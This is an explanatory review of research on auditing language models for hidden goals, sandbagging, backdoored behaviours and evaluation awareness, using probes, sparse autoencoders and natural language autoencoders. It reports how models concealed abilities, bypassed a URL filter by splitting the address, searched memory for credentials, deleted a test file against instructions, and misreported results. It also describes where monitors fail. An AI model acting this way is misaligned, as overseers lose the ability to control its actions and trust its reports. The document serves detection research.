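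People would share only text, namely the rules and a few hundred example sentences for each concept. Anyone who wants to monitor a new model still has to do the following:

1. Ask the model to revise each example sentence while thinking about the concept, and record its activations as it writes.
2. Train a small neural network on these activations to detect all the concepts at once.
3. Set a threshold for each concept.

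On Mistral-7B, the rules had a mean AUROC of 0.99 across nine kinds of misuse. A detector trained directly on misuse conversations did nearly as well, at 0.97, but it flagged 7% of harmless conversations on similar topics, while the rules flagged almost none. The same sentences and rules also worked on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, although activations from weaker models were sometimes noisier.

These scores may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote both the example sentences and the test conversations. On one outside collection of ordinary chats, the false alarm rate was 8.8%. The system caught 76% of phishing examples from another outside collection, using rules that an automated tool had written.

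Combining concepts with AND makes an alarm stronger evidence of a real case, but it makes the absence of an alarm weaker evidence that a case is harmless. Suppose two concept detectors each catch 90% of real cases and wrongly fire on 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. A rule that requires both to fire will wrongly flag only 0.25% of harmless cases, but it will catch only 81% of real ones.

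An auditor could try to write a similar rule for deception, but it would be hard to calibrate. Rozenfeld and colleagues set their thresholds using known examples of misuse, and there are few known examples of a model deceiving its developers. They also took their activations from models told to think about a concept, so the doubt about probes trained on instructed lies applies too.

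## Blind audits of models with hidden goals or concealed abilities

Unlike the researchers who tested the sleeper agents, an auditor examining a new model doesn't know what it might be hiding. Blind audits imitate this situation. Researchers plant a behaviour in a model, other people or an AI agent investigate the model without knowing what the behaviour is, and the researchers compare the findings with what they planted.

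An audit can try to detect whether a model is hiding something, or to identify what it is hiding. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) focuses on detection. It describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Some of the models were harmless, and the auditors had to pick out the ones that were concealing their abilities. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) focuses on identification. It provides 56 models that all hide some behaviour, which an investigator has to name.

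### Naming the hidden behaviour in AuditBench

The main AuditBench models are versions of Llama-3.3-70B with 14 behaviours between them, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour comes in four versions. Two learned it from 40,000 documents that describe it, and two from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. All four were then trained not to admit the behaviour, with one version in each pair trained more strongly than the other.

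The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Each audit has three steps:

1. The agent chats with the target, choosing its own messages and instructions. In most configurations it also has one extra tool.
2. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent stops and lists ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.
3. Another language model checks whether any of the ten guesses is right.

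The researchers ran this 16 times for each combination of target and tool. The table shows some of the average success rates.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None (default) | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated user-message sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three without automation | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

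The three best tools are text completion, user-message sampling and prefilling, none of which reads the model's activations. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. User-message sampling has the model write the user's next message, and prefilling forces its reply to begin with words the investigator chose. The agent made poor use of the plain versions, and never called text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In the automated versions, a second model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once and returns all the replies, so the agent has much more to read.

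The five tools that did use the model's internals were an SAE, two kinds of steering vector, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and the logit lens. The logit lens treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and lists the words they make most likely.

On document-trained models with the milder further training, these internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. Steering towards honesty lowered success by 11 points, so the other four tools must have raised it by about 11 points on average. Activation oracles and a steering vector derived from prefilled confessions helped most. On demonstration-trained models with the milder training, average success stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger training, the internal tools lowered average success by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

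A tool can lower the agent's success rate by misleading it. Models steered towards honesty often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the agent wasted time investigating these confessions.

SAEs gave little benefit on any kind of target model, although they helped in individual cases. On one model biased against AI regulation, the default agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, which showed active features for AI governance and regulation, the agent found it in 8 runs. It found the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with automated prefilling, which doesn't read activations.

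AuditBench also involves two of the kinds of reuse described earlier. Sheshadri and colleagues applied an SAE made for the original Llama, unchanged, to every target, which is direct reuse on a successor. For the steering vectors, they kept the example texts but recomputed the vector on each target, which is recipe reuse.

Direct reuse may partly explain the SAE's weak results, since fine-tuning can change which of a base model's features activate. But the logit lens, which doesn't use a dictionary, helped just as little. The agent also failed to use some good clues from the SAE. In a model that cheats on programming tests by hardcoding the answers, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

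Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. Checking whether evidence fits a given hypothesis is easier than coming up with the right hypothesis. They think the gap may narrow as agents improve, and models much stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5 now exist.

### How much depends on the target's training

Average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest kind of target and 22.2% on the hardest. All of these targets started from the same Llama model, so the difference must come from how the researchers trained the behaviour in and what training followed, not from architecture. The researchers also made Qwen 3 14B versions and confirmed that these showed the behaviours, but didn't report how well the tools worked on them. AuditBench therefore shows that a tool that works on one model can fail on another with the same architecture, but not how much harder transfer to a new architecture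 would be.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, varied training and architecture on a smaller scale. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour.) They trained 61 models from OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, each to have one of three harmless behaviours, such as believing false facts about baking cakes or bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might do better on one model just because its behaviour was stronger.

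Even with this control, the training method and the source of the training data strongly affected how much the internal tools revealed. The order of the training data hardly mattered, though the researchers checked this only for the cake behaviour, with three orderings. They also trained new models to imitate the replies of the directly trained ones. Auditing with activation oracles identified the right behaviour in 16.3% of cases for the imitators, compared with 41.1% for the directly trained models.

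Architecture also mattered. For some behaviours, the training methods that left the most readable traces differed between OLMo and Gemma. Szablewski and colleagues therefore warn that a technique validated on one base model needs further tests on others.

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) looked for a predictor of these differences by measuring how much each target had kept of its base model's general knowledge, chat quality and natural style. Across 19 of the OLMo models from the previous study, the logit lens tended to reveal more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. This suggests that training that erodes a model's general knowledge can make a tool look worse than it is.

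The pattern was less consistent in a new set of models based on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers gave these models medical biases, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients, and had an agent audit 163 of them. They also applied the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers. Among models with the racial bias, the lens revealed more of the bias in those with more accurate medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with a gender bias, it revealed less in those with better chat quality (−0.40).

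The agent had the most success with the racial bias and the least with an age bias. Wang, Bau and Wallace note that these links are all correlations, so they don't show that staying close to the base model makes a behaviour easier or harder to find.

A success rate measured on planted behaviours applies to a new model only if that model resembles the targets. Nobody knows whether any of AuditBench's four kinds of target resembles a model that acquired a hidden goal by accident, or which kind is closest.

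Behaviours that nobody planted may be harder for these tools. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary models and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, when Gemma-3-27B explained a script containing the function randomNum(max, min), it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the parameters to a and b, it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

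The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. Its predictions were no better when it could use activation oracles, SAEs or a tool that describes activations in words than when it had only the conversation.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up as something out of place, such as an active feature for a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of Gemma's mistake was in the prompt, so a feature for "maximum" would have looked normal. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but rarely connected them.

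This study gives a reason to expect the tools to succeed less often on natural behaviours than on planted ones. It doesn't show that they would miss a hidden goal, which might produce out-of-place activity even if it arose by accident.

### The sandbagging game

Sandbagging is especially worrying when the concealed abilities are dangerous. Developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly by testing what it can do, so a model that hides its skill at hacking might get weaker safeguards than it needs.

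In the UK AI Security Institute's game, a red team prepared five models. Cedar sandbagged on many kinds of task, and Oak sandbagged only on a set of hacking exercises. Both performed better when given a password, which let the researchers confirm that the models had the hidden abilities. Baobab, Maple and Yew were harmless. A blue team of three or four people received the five models and their test results, along with Llama-3.1-8B, which they knew to be harmless.

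In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and probe activations. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the probability they gave that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
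| Oak | Sandbags on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. After the first phase, they wrote that Cedar was the only model they were confident should be deployed. Yew was functionally a copy of the Llama model they trusted, yet they suspected it most. The scoring rules rewarded strong statements, so the team probably exaggerated their confidence, but that doesn't explain why they found Cedar the least suspicious.

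Most of these errors came from transcripts and prompting. The deception probes did better, at least on Cedar. The blue team built a probe on each model in the same way, using true and false statements that followed an instruction to play an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's scores were clearly higher than the trusted model's across many tasks, in both a middle layer and the last one. After the game, the researchers confirmed that the scores fell when the password unlocked Cedar's abilities. The scores didn't fall just because Cedar gave fewer wrong answers.

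This is encouraging because the probe learned from instructed lies, while nothing in Cedar's prompts told it to underperform. In the cross-dataset tests on smaller models, probes trained on roleplay had rated sandbagging as less deceptive than honest answers. One result on Cedar was still strange, because in tic-tac-toe the probe signalled more deception when Cedar played correctly than when it sandbagged by blundering.

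The same recipe failed on Oak. The probe's scores were no higher when Oak was sandbagging than when the password had unlocked it. Cedar and Oak are both versions of Llama-3.3-70B, so the difference must again come from their later training.

The blue team noticed that something was wrong with Oak's probe. They had told each model to underperform by varying amounts, and Oak's probe scores didn't rise with the amount of underperformance they requested. An auditor could run the same check on any model that follows such instructions. A probe that passes might still miss real sandbagging, but the check can keep an auditor from trusting a broken probe's low scores.

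The probes also raised false alarms. On Baobab and Oak, they fired on harmless habits of phrasing. Maple's scores looked high against the team's small baseline of ordinary conversations, but not against the larger and more varied baseline that the researchers used after the game. Thresholds for harmful-request probes had a similar problem.

The blue team had so many confusing results that it didn't trust the probes enough to act on their correct alarm for Cedar. False alarms would be a bigger problem outside the game if fewer than two in five models sandbag. If one model in twenty sandbags, and a probe flags 90% of sandbagging models and 20% of harmless ones, only about 19% of the flagged models would be sandbagging.

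After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried tools the blue team hadn't used. They trained a probe specifically to detect sandbagging, using transcripts in which Llama-3.1-8B had or hadn't been told to underperform. The probe flagged Cedar on the hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe, but not on a set of reasoning tasks where Cedar was also sandbagging, and it missed Oak.

The researchers also applied an SAE made for the original Llama-3.3-70B. On the two sandbagging models, it showed features related to programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have made an auditor suspicious. But the original model's most active feature on the tests was for refusing unethical requests, even though that model wasn't sandbagging. The researchers remained divided about whether the SAE would have helped.

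### Restoring an ability without proving it was hidden

The most useful method was to fine-tune a model on a single correct demonstration of the task. This raised Cedar's performance above its password-unlocked level, which is how the blue team caught Cedar in the second phase. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, but when the researchers did so later, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

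The training sometimes improved harmless models too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the blue team kept suspecting it. Oak's large gain also overstated how much it had been hiding, since the password raised its score by only 13 points. The training shows what a model can do after a little help, which isn't quite what it was concealing.

For dangerous abilities, training the model on a demonstration may be enough. Suppose a model scores 30% on a test of hacking skill, and its developer requires extra safeguards at 50%. If training on one demonstration raises the score to 60%, the developer should add the safeguards whether the model was sandbagging or merely needed an example. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging for now. The training doesn't require the new model to share any features with an older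 one, because the demonstration depends only on the task.

The method needs a correct demonstration of the right kind of task. Training on other tasks restored many of Cedar's abilities but almost none of Oak's. Both models also learned to sandbag through direct training. A model that sandbagged to protect its own goals might perform well during training and still underperform elsewhere.

### Whether a shared feature helps to detect or to identify

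Building a detector requires examples of the property it detects, so an auditor who reuses one from an older model can test the new model only for properties they already know to look for, such as deception. This makes a reused detector better suited to detecting that something is hidden than to identifying it. Cedar's deception scores indicated that something was wrong, but not what the model could really do.

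*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested separate probes for different types of deception, mostly in Gemma 2 9B. In 8 of 16 cases, the probe for a given type was among the three that detected it best. But many of the probes also responded to evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which suggests they partly detect a general intention to deceive. If models share a feature for that intention, a probe reused on another model could detect many types of deception without identifying the type.

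*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies two released Qwen3 models that are censored and often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they have the information.

The researchers found that a model could judge quite accurately whether its own answers were false, and that linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements did about as well with less compute. But an auditor who learns that an answer about Tiananmen Square is false still doesn't know what happened there. To recover the missing facts, the researchers had to get the models to state them, for example by giving the models plain text to continue.

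The best of these prompting methods also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, although none eliminated all false answers. The researchers didn't report applying the probes to those models.

A shared dictionary might help more with identification, because it contains features for many particular subjects. In the AuditBench model biased against AI regulation, the SAE helped by showing the agent what to ask about. Features for common subjects may also be more widely shared between models than features for rare ones like strategic deception. The auditor would still have to work out what an active feature means, and the AuditBench agent often failed at that step.

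Auditors could also keep a separate detector for each hidden behaviour found so far and run them all on every new model. An alarm would both detect and identify the behaviour, provided the detector still worked. There would be no detector for a behaviour that nobody had seen before.

### Detectors for dangerous knowledge

The sandbagging game tested general abilities, and its hacking exercises came closest to testing a dangerous one. An auditor might also want to know whether a model knows how to make a chemical weapon, even if it always refuses to discuss it. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether a detector built to find such knowledge in one model works on another.

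The nearest evidence comes from probes for harmful requests and harmful text. Tsatsos's probe for harmful requests carried over from base models to their successors. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested probes for dangerous biological and chemical requests on Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 models, but it seems to have built the probes for each model, which would be recipe reuse. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.1-8B detected harmful content with F1 scores of 83% to 99%, but says it hasn't validated transfer to other models.

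None of these probes measures a model's knowledge. If two models are given the same question about nerve agents and only one can answer it correctly, a probe for dangerous requests should flag the question in both.

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) did look for the knowledge itself in models after unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. At each layer, they trained a small decoder to produce the supposedly forgotten answers from the model's activations, then tested the decoder on questions it hadn't seen.

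Much of the unlearned knowledge was still in the model. For example, after Llama-2-7B had unlearned a set of news articles, it gave the wrong year for a party described in one of them, but the decoder at layer 28 produced the right year. The researchers also recovered suppressed knowledge on WMDP, a benchmark that uses multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

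They explain how a model can keep information that never reaches its output. In its last step, the model turns its final activations R into a score for each word:

V = WR + b

The probabilities of the words depend only on the differences between their scores. Suppose the knowledge lies along a direction v, and Wv has the same entry for every word. Moving the activations along v might then raise the scores of two words from 1 and 2 to 4 and 5 without changing their probabilities. A decoder that reads the activations directly can still recover the knowledge.

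The type of detector mattered here too. An unlearning method called RMU had seemed to work well when tested with linear probes, but the decoders recovered much of the information it was supposed to remove. So when a linear probe finds nothing, the knowledge may still be present in a form the probe can't read.

The decoders wouldn't help an auditor who didn't know what to look for, because training one requires examples of the forgotten answers. Each decoder works on a single layer of a single model. Researchers can repeat Reisizadeh and colleagues' method on new models, but the team didn't test whether a decoder from one model works on another.

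Models that refuse equally often can also differ in their dangerous concepts. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of Qwen1.5 models. Both models in each pair had safety training, but one was first trained on 1,000 harmful examples. After safety training, both refused almost all harmful requests. The researchers used the Jacobian lens to list the 20 words ranked highest for a layer's activations while a model was answering. A language model then counted the words that named harmful goals or methods, such as "phishing".

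The models with a harmful past had slightly more of these words. The largest average difference, in the 4-billion-parameter models, was about 0.1 words per list of 20. An auditor would struggle to notice this without a twin model for comparison, and new releases don't come with one. Yang and colleagues also fitted the lens separately to each model and used only one model family, so their results don't show whether the method would transfer.

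A direct test seems feasible, since Bakker and Louizos have already transferred a probe for correct exam answers from a small Llama model to a much larger one. Researchers could transfer a similar probe to a model that has unlearned hazardous knowledge, show that model right and wrong answers to WMDP questions, and check whether the probe still distinguishes them. Success would be good evidence that a transferred probe can find suppressed knowledge. But if the probe failed, the knowledge might still be there, as it was when Bakker and Louizos's probe for mathematical solutions failed on GPT-OSS-20B.

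## How developers audit one frontier model after another

In AuditBench and the sandbagging game, the researchers planted the hidden behaviours themselves, so they could check the auditors' answers. A developer preparing to release a new frontier model has no known answers to check against, and the model keeps changing while people study it.

Anthropic publishes system cards with new models to report on their abilities and safety tests, and these cards describe in some detail how it audits successive models. Four of the cards it published between April and September 2026 contain a "white-box" section on what Anthropic found in the model's activations.

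### Instruments built while the model was still training

The first, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, covers a model that only selected partners could use, largely because of its hacking skills. Anthropic seems to have built all of its main instruments from versions of Mythos Preview itself:

- It trained an SAE on one snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant). The SAE reads a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.
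- It trained an earlier version of the model to take a single activation and describe it in words. Anthropic calls this an activation verbaliser.
- It computed directions for emotions and personality traits by subtracting average activations on contrasting texts, a method it had already published.

When developers compute the emotion and personality directions again, they reuse the method for finding them. They reused the SAE and the verbaliser themselves, but only on other versions of the same model.

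Anthropic used the SAE to monitor post-training in five steps:

1. An automated pipeline wrote pairs of contrasting texts for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). Researchers used these to pick out SAE features for each concept, and added features they had noticed in individual transcripts.
2. They periodically sampled transcripts from training and recorded the highest activation of each feature in each one.
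3. They flagged a transcript if that maximum was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.
4. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The pipeline dropped groups where a feature had activated for a dull reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction.
5. Researchers read the most concerning transcripts.

The percentile rule is easy to apply to a new model because it doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. In any model, a feature will flag about 1% of transcripts that resemble the calibration set. But with 50 features that activate independently, 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%, of ordinary transcripts would trigger at least one, which helps explain why Claude had to sort the flagged transcripts first. The rule also doesn't measure how much deception the features miss, since each feature flags about 1% of transcripts resembling the calibration set whether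 deception is common or absent.

The alarms helped auditors find real problems. A "strategic manipulation" feature activated while Mythos Preview searched the file system for the criteria that would decide its score. In another case, features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security activated when the model couldn't finish a browser task with its own tools and found another way to run commands. Anthropic fixed some of the training problems it found this way, but says it never trained directly on the features' activations.

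### Features whose effects changed

Using one SAE throughout post-training makes sense only if its features keep their meaning. Anthropic tested part of this assumption by steering the model with individual features, and found that the effects of steering often changed during post-training. It also found no clear relationship between a feature's effect on behaviour and how much its typical activation had shifted.

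This makes it hard to attribute a change in behaviour to a feature becoming more active. Suppose a feature has an average strength of 2 early in training, and each unit of strength raises the chance of a reckless action by 3 percentage points. Later its average strength is 3, but each unit now lowers the chance by 1 point. A monitor that tracked only strength would show a 50% increase, even though the feature's contribution had gone from +6 points to −3.

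Even in a single snapshot, the effect of a feature could depend on its strength. In one transcript, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials for a task and searched other programs' memory for them. Subtracting a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made it do the task by ordinary means. Adding the feature also reduced the searching, but because the model refused to continue. In other settings, adding a moderate amount of a feature increased misbehaviour, while adding more suppressed it.

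Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden action and the fact that it is bad. An active feature could then mean that the model is about to break a rule or about to refuse.

These findings concern what features do. A feature's effects could change while it still activates on the same inputs, and the card doesn't report a test of whether this happens. Galichin and colleagues' work on base and chat models gives some reason to doubt that it does, since fine-tuning in those models mostly changed when existing features activated.

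Anthropic had more success with a much simpler method, which was to search the training data for phrases and commands from the unwanted behaviour. In some cases it found examples that had directly rewarded that behaviour.

### Natural language autoencoders

The verbaliser is one half of a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA rewrites an activation as a few short passages of text instead of a sum of dictionary features. The verbaliser V turns an activation h into a description z, and a second model, the reconstructor R, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average of

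‖h − R(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. It goes as follows:

1. Researchers make two copies of the target model. The verbaliser keeps all of its layers, and the reconstructor keeps only those up to the layer that the NLA will read.
2. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarises snippets of text. The verbaliser learns to write the summary when given the target's activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the summary. Without this warm-up the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word.
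3. The verbaliser then describes new activations, and reinforcement learning rewards the descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions.

The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If these two averages are 0.15 and 0.5, the NLA explains 70% of the variance. The warm-up alone typically reached 30% to 40%, and the finished NLAs reached 60% to 80%.

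This procedure doesn't reward descriptions for being true. The researchers worried that the two models might develop a private code. But paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions contain many false details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, an NLA might mention a king who doesn't appear in it. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more often true. But the researchers could check this only for claims about the text. Claims about what the model is thinking matter more to an auditor, and nobody can check those directly.

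Each target model needs its own NLA because the verbaliser and the reconstructor have to work in the target's coordinates, as a copy of the target already does.

The requirement seems to be looser for versions of the same model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between different fine-tuned versions, although they didn't study this carefully. They usually start a Claude NLA from a snapshot early in post-training, and it also appears to work on the pretrained model and on other branches. Harmful-request probes also carried over from base models to their successors.

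Building an NLA for every new model takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. Running the NLA also takes a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer transcripts.

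### An audit with and without an NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its training data included documents about a made-up study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, such as by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that Haiku's odd habits all came from what it had learned about reward models.

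Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA and no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help. They showed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea connecting those habits.

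The NLA and the SAE were both trained on generic text that didn't mention the made-up study. But the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, which had already been trained on text about the study. The researchers think the NLA's training elicited this knowledge. If so, an NLA built from another model might have done worse, even with a perfect map between the two models' activation spaces, because that model wouldn't have learned about the study.

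An NLA that finds nothing is weak evidence that there is nothing to find, since at least 85% of these audits failed. The result also depended on which layer the NLA read. The researchers used one just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA two thirds of the way through, the depth the researchers chose for their main NLAs on three Claude models, mentioned some of the individual biases but never reward models. An auditor of a new model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

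Agents did not need NLAs when they could search only the pretraining data, which contained the planted documents. Searching for "reward model" usually found these documents almost immediately.

### Later Claude models

The table summarises the white-box sections of the four cards. Fable and Mythos models with the same number have the same weights but different safeguards.

| Model | Card | How transcripts were selected | Main tools | Version examined |
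|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | SAE features, plus known cases of misbehaviour | SAE, verbaliser, steering | Various early versions |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Probes, plus known cases of misbehaviour | Probes, NLA, steering | A different version for some analyses |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Monitoring of behaviour | NLA | An early snapshot |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Monitoring of behaviour | NLA | An early snapshot |

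Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, describes the widest use of probes. Researchers trained probes for dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and other concerns, then ran them on every transcript for most of post-training. An investigator agent built on Claude then used an NLA to examine the most concerning transcripts. Running the probes first makes sense because they take much less compute.

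In one audit, Mythos 5 needed data from a website, but its instructions forbade direct internet access and a filter blocked its first attempt. In its visible reasoning, it described the next step as checking whether the network was reachable. The command it wrote split the web address into fragments, which the NLA described as a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter".

Some of the useful flags came from unexpected probes. For example, a probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which the model had copied a reference solution from a project's history and presented the result as ordinary engineering. This suggests that the probes most relevant to cheating might have missed the case, although the card doesn't give their scores.

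Anthropic warns against treating NLA descriptions as reliable readings of the model's thoughts. It takes a description as a sign that the model associates its situation with a concept, not as proof that the model is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) failed to detect awareness of a grader in two models. In one transcript, Mythos Preview deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify test files. The verbaliser's output mentioned a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but researchers found no SAE feature for grader awareness. They trusted the verbaliser and suspected that the SAE was too small. On Mythos 5, they again couldn't measure grader awareness with SAEs, although NLAs and probes detected it. An auditor who used only SAEs would have got the same falsely reassuring result on both models.

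The two later cards describe a narrower process. In July, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that Anthropic ran the NLA investigator on transcripts its behavioural monitoring had already flagged. One came from an expense audit in which two overlapping rules counted the same receipt twice. The model's visible reasoning included a plan to note the overlap, but its final report gave the inflated total without mentioning it. The NLA's output had included the thought that "the grader likely won't care".

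Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 repeated the process in September and rated how much each finding revealed about the model's motives. For example, the investigator found that the model had reported results from a simulation it never ran, and the NLA described the passage as fabricated. Anthropic concluded that the findings resembled those from earlier models and did not indicate significant misalignment.

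This process can help explain why a model misbehaved, but it isn't designed to find a model that behaves well while hiding something. Such a model would produce few suspicious transcripts, so developers would seldom use the NLA on it. Running probes on every transcript, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5, might at least detect a hidden motive.

Anthropic based its overall judgements mostly on behaviour and used white-box evidence as a check. In the two later cards, the white-box analysis is part of the discussion of how reliable the alignment assessment is, where Anthropic considers whether a clever model could have fooled its other tests. For Mythos 5, Anthropic had four reasons for staying fairly confident in the results, one of which was that it could suppress the model's awareness of being tested.

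The check may matter more as models improve. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling its visible reasoning and at completing secret tasks undetected, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. But all the activations in the white-box section of the model's system card came from an early snapshot, so this analysis could not have found any concealment the model learned in later training.

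### Probes for evaluation awareness

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested. This could undermine an audit, because the model might behave well only during tests. The Opus 5 card reports that the UK AI Security Institute showed models real deployment data alongside synthetic copies and asked them to tell the two apart. Opus 5 answered correctly 95% of the time, compared with 72% for the older Opus 4.7. Anthropic also says that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use.

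Anthropic applied the verbaliser just before each of Mythos Preview's replies to detect awareness that the model didn't mention. In Anthropic's automated audits, 7.6% of replies showed some awareness, usually unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 replies from ordinary coding work inside the company, the figure was roughly 0.3%.

Anthropic also built a probe from pairs of prompts that described the same situation with and without saying it was a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so Anthropic chose its detailed examples from transcripts that both methods had flagged.

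For Mythos 5 it compared three measures on each transcript:

- Three probes read 300 tokens. Researchers took each probe's highest score, expressed it in standard deviations above the average for real deployment, and averaged the three results.
- An NLA described the same 300 tokens, and a grader calculated the share of descriptions that showed evaluation awareness.
- Researchers asked the model how likely it was that the transcript came from a test.

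All three measures scored tests higher than real use, and more suspicious scenarios higher than less suspicious ones. But across individual transcripts they were only weakly correlated. They disagreed most about tests built from real coding sessions. The probes rated these tests about as realistic as actual deployment, but the NLA and the model itself rated them much less realistic. A developer that used only the probes might have concluded that it had solved the problem of unrealistic tests.

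Anthropic suggests that the measures may capture different kinds of awareness, or that some may be noisy or biased. Noise alone could produce this pattern. Suppose each measure equals the model's true awareness plus independent noise with four times the variance of that awareness. The correlation between any two measures is then 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Averages over hundreds of transcripts could still clearly separate tests from real use, but a score for a single transcript would mean little. A probe that passes a check on group averages may therefore be unsuitable for judging individual cases.

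Similar probes rebuilt on a new model also had different effects when researchers used them for steering. In an early version of Mythos Preview, suppressing three directions related to evaluation awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model mention tests less. In Mythos 5, Anthropic rebuilt two of these directions and replaced the third. Only one of the three, the direction for behaving differently when observed, clearly had both effects.

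Even that result is hard to interpret, because some control directions, built from sentences on unrelated subjects such as trains, increased misaligned behaviour about as much. The steering was also ten times weaker on Mythos 5, which could alone explain the difference between the models.

### What carries over

Anthropic reuses its auditing methods from one model to the next, but mostly treats each trained instrument as specific to one model. Nearly everything it carries over is text or rules, such as lists of worrying concepts, ways of writing contrasting prompts, the procedure for training an NLA, and scenarios for automated audits. It also reuses whole models as auditors, since these only need to read and write text. For instance, Mythos Preview acted as the investigator in the steering tests on Mythos 5.

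Anthropic appears to rebuild its activation-reading tools for each new model. The Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 cards don't specify which weights their NLAs started from, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually start from a version of the model being studied, which suggests that these NLAs did too.

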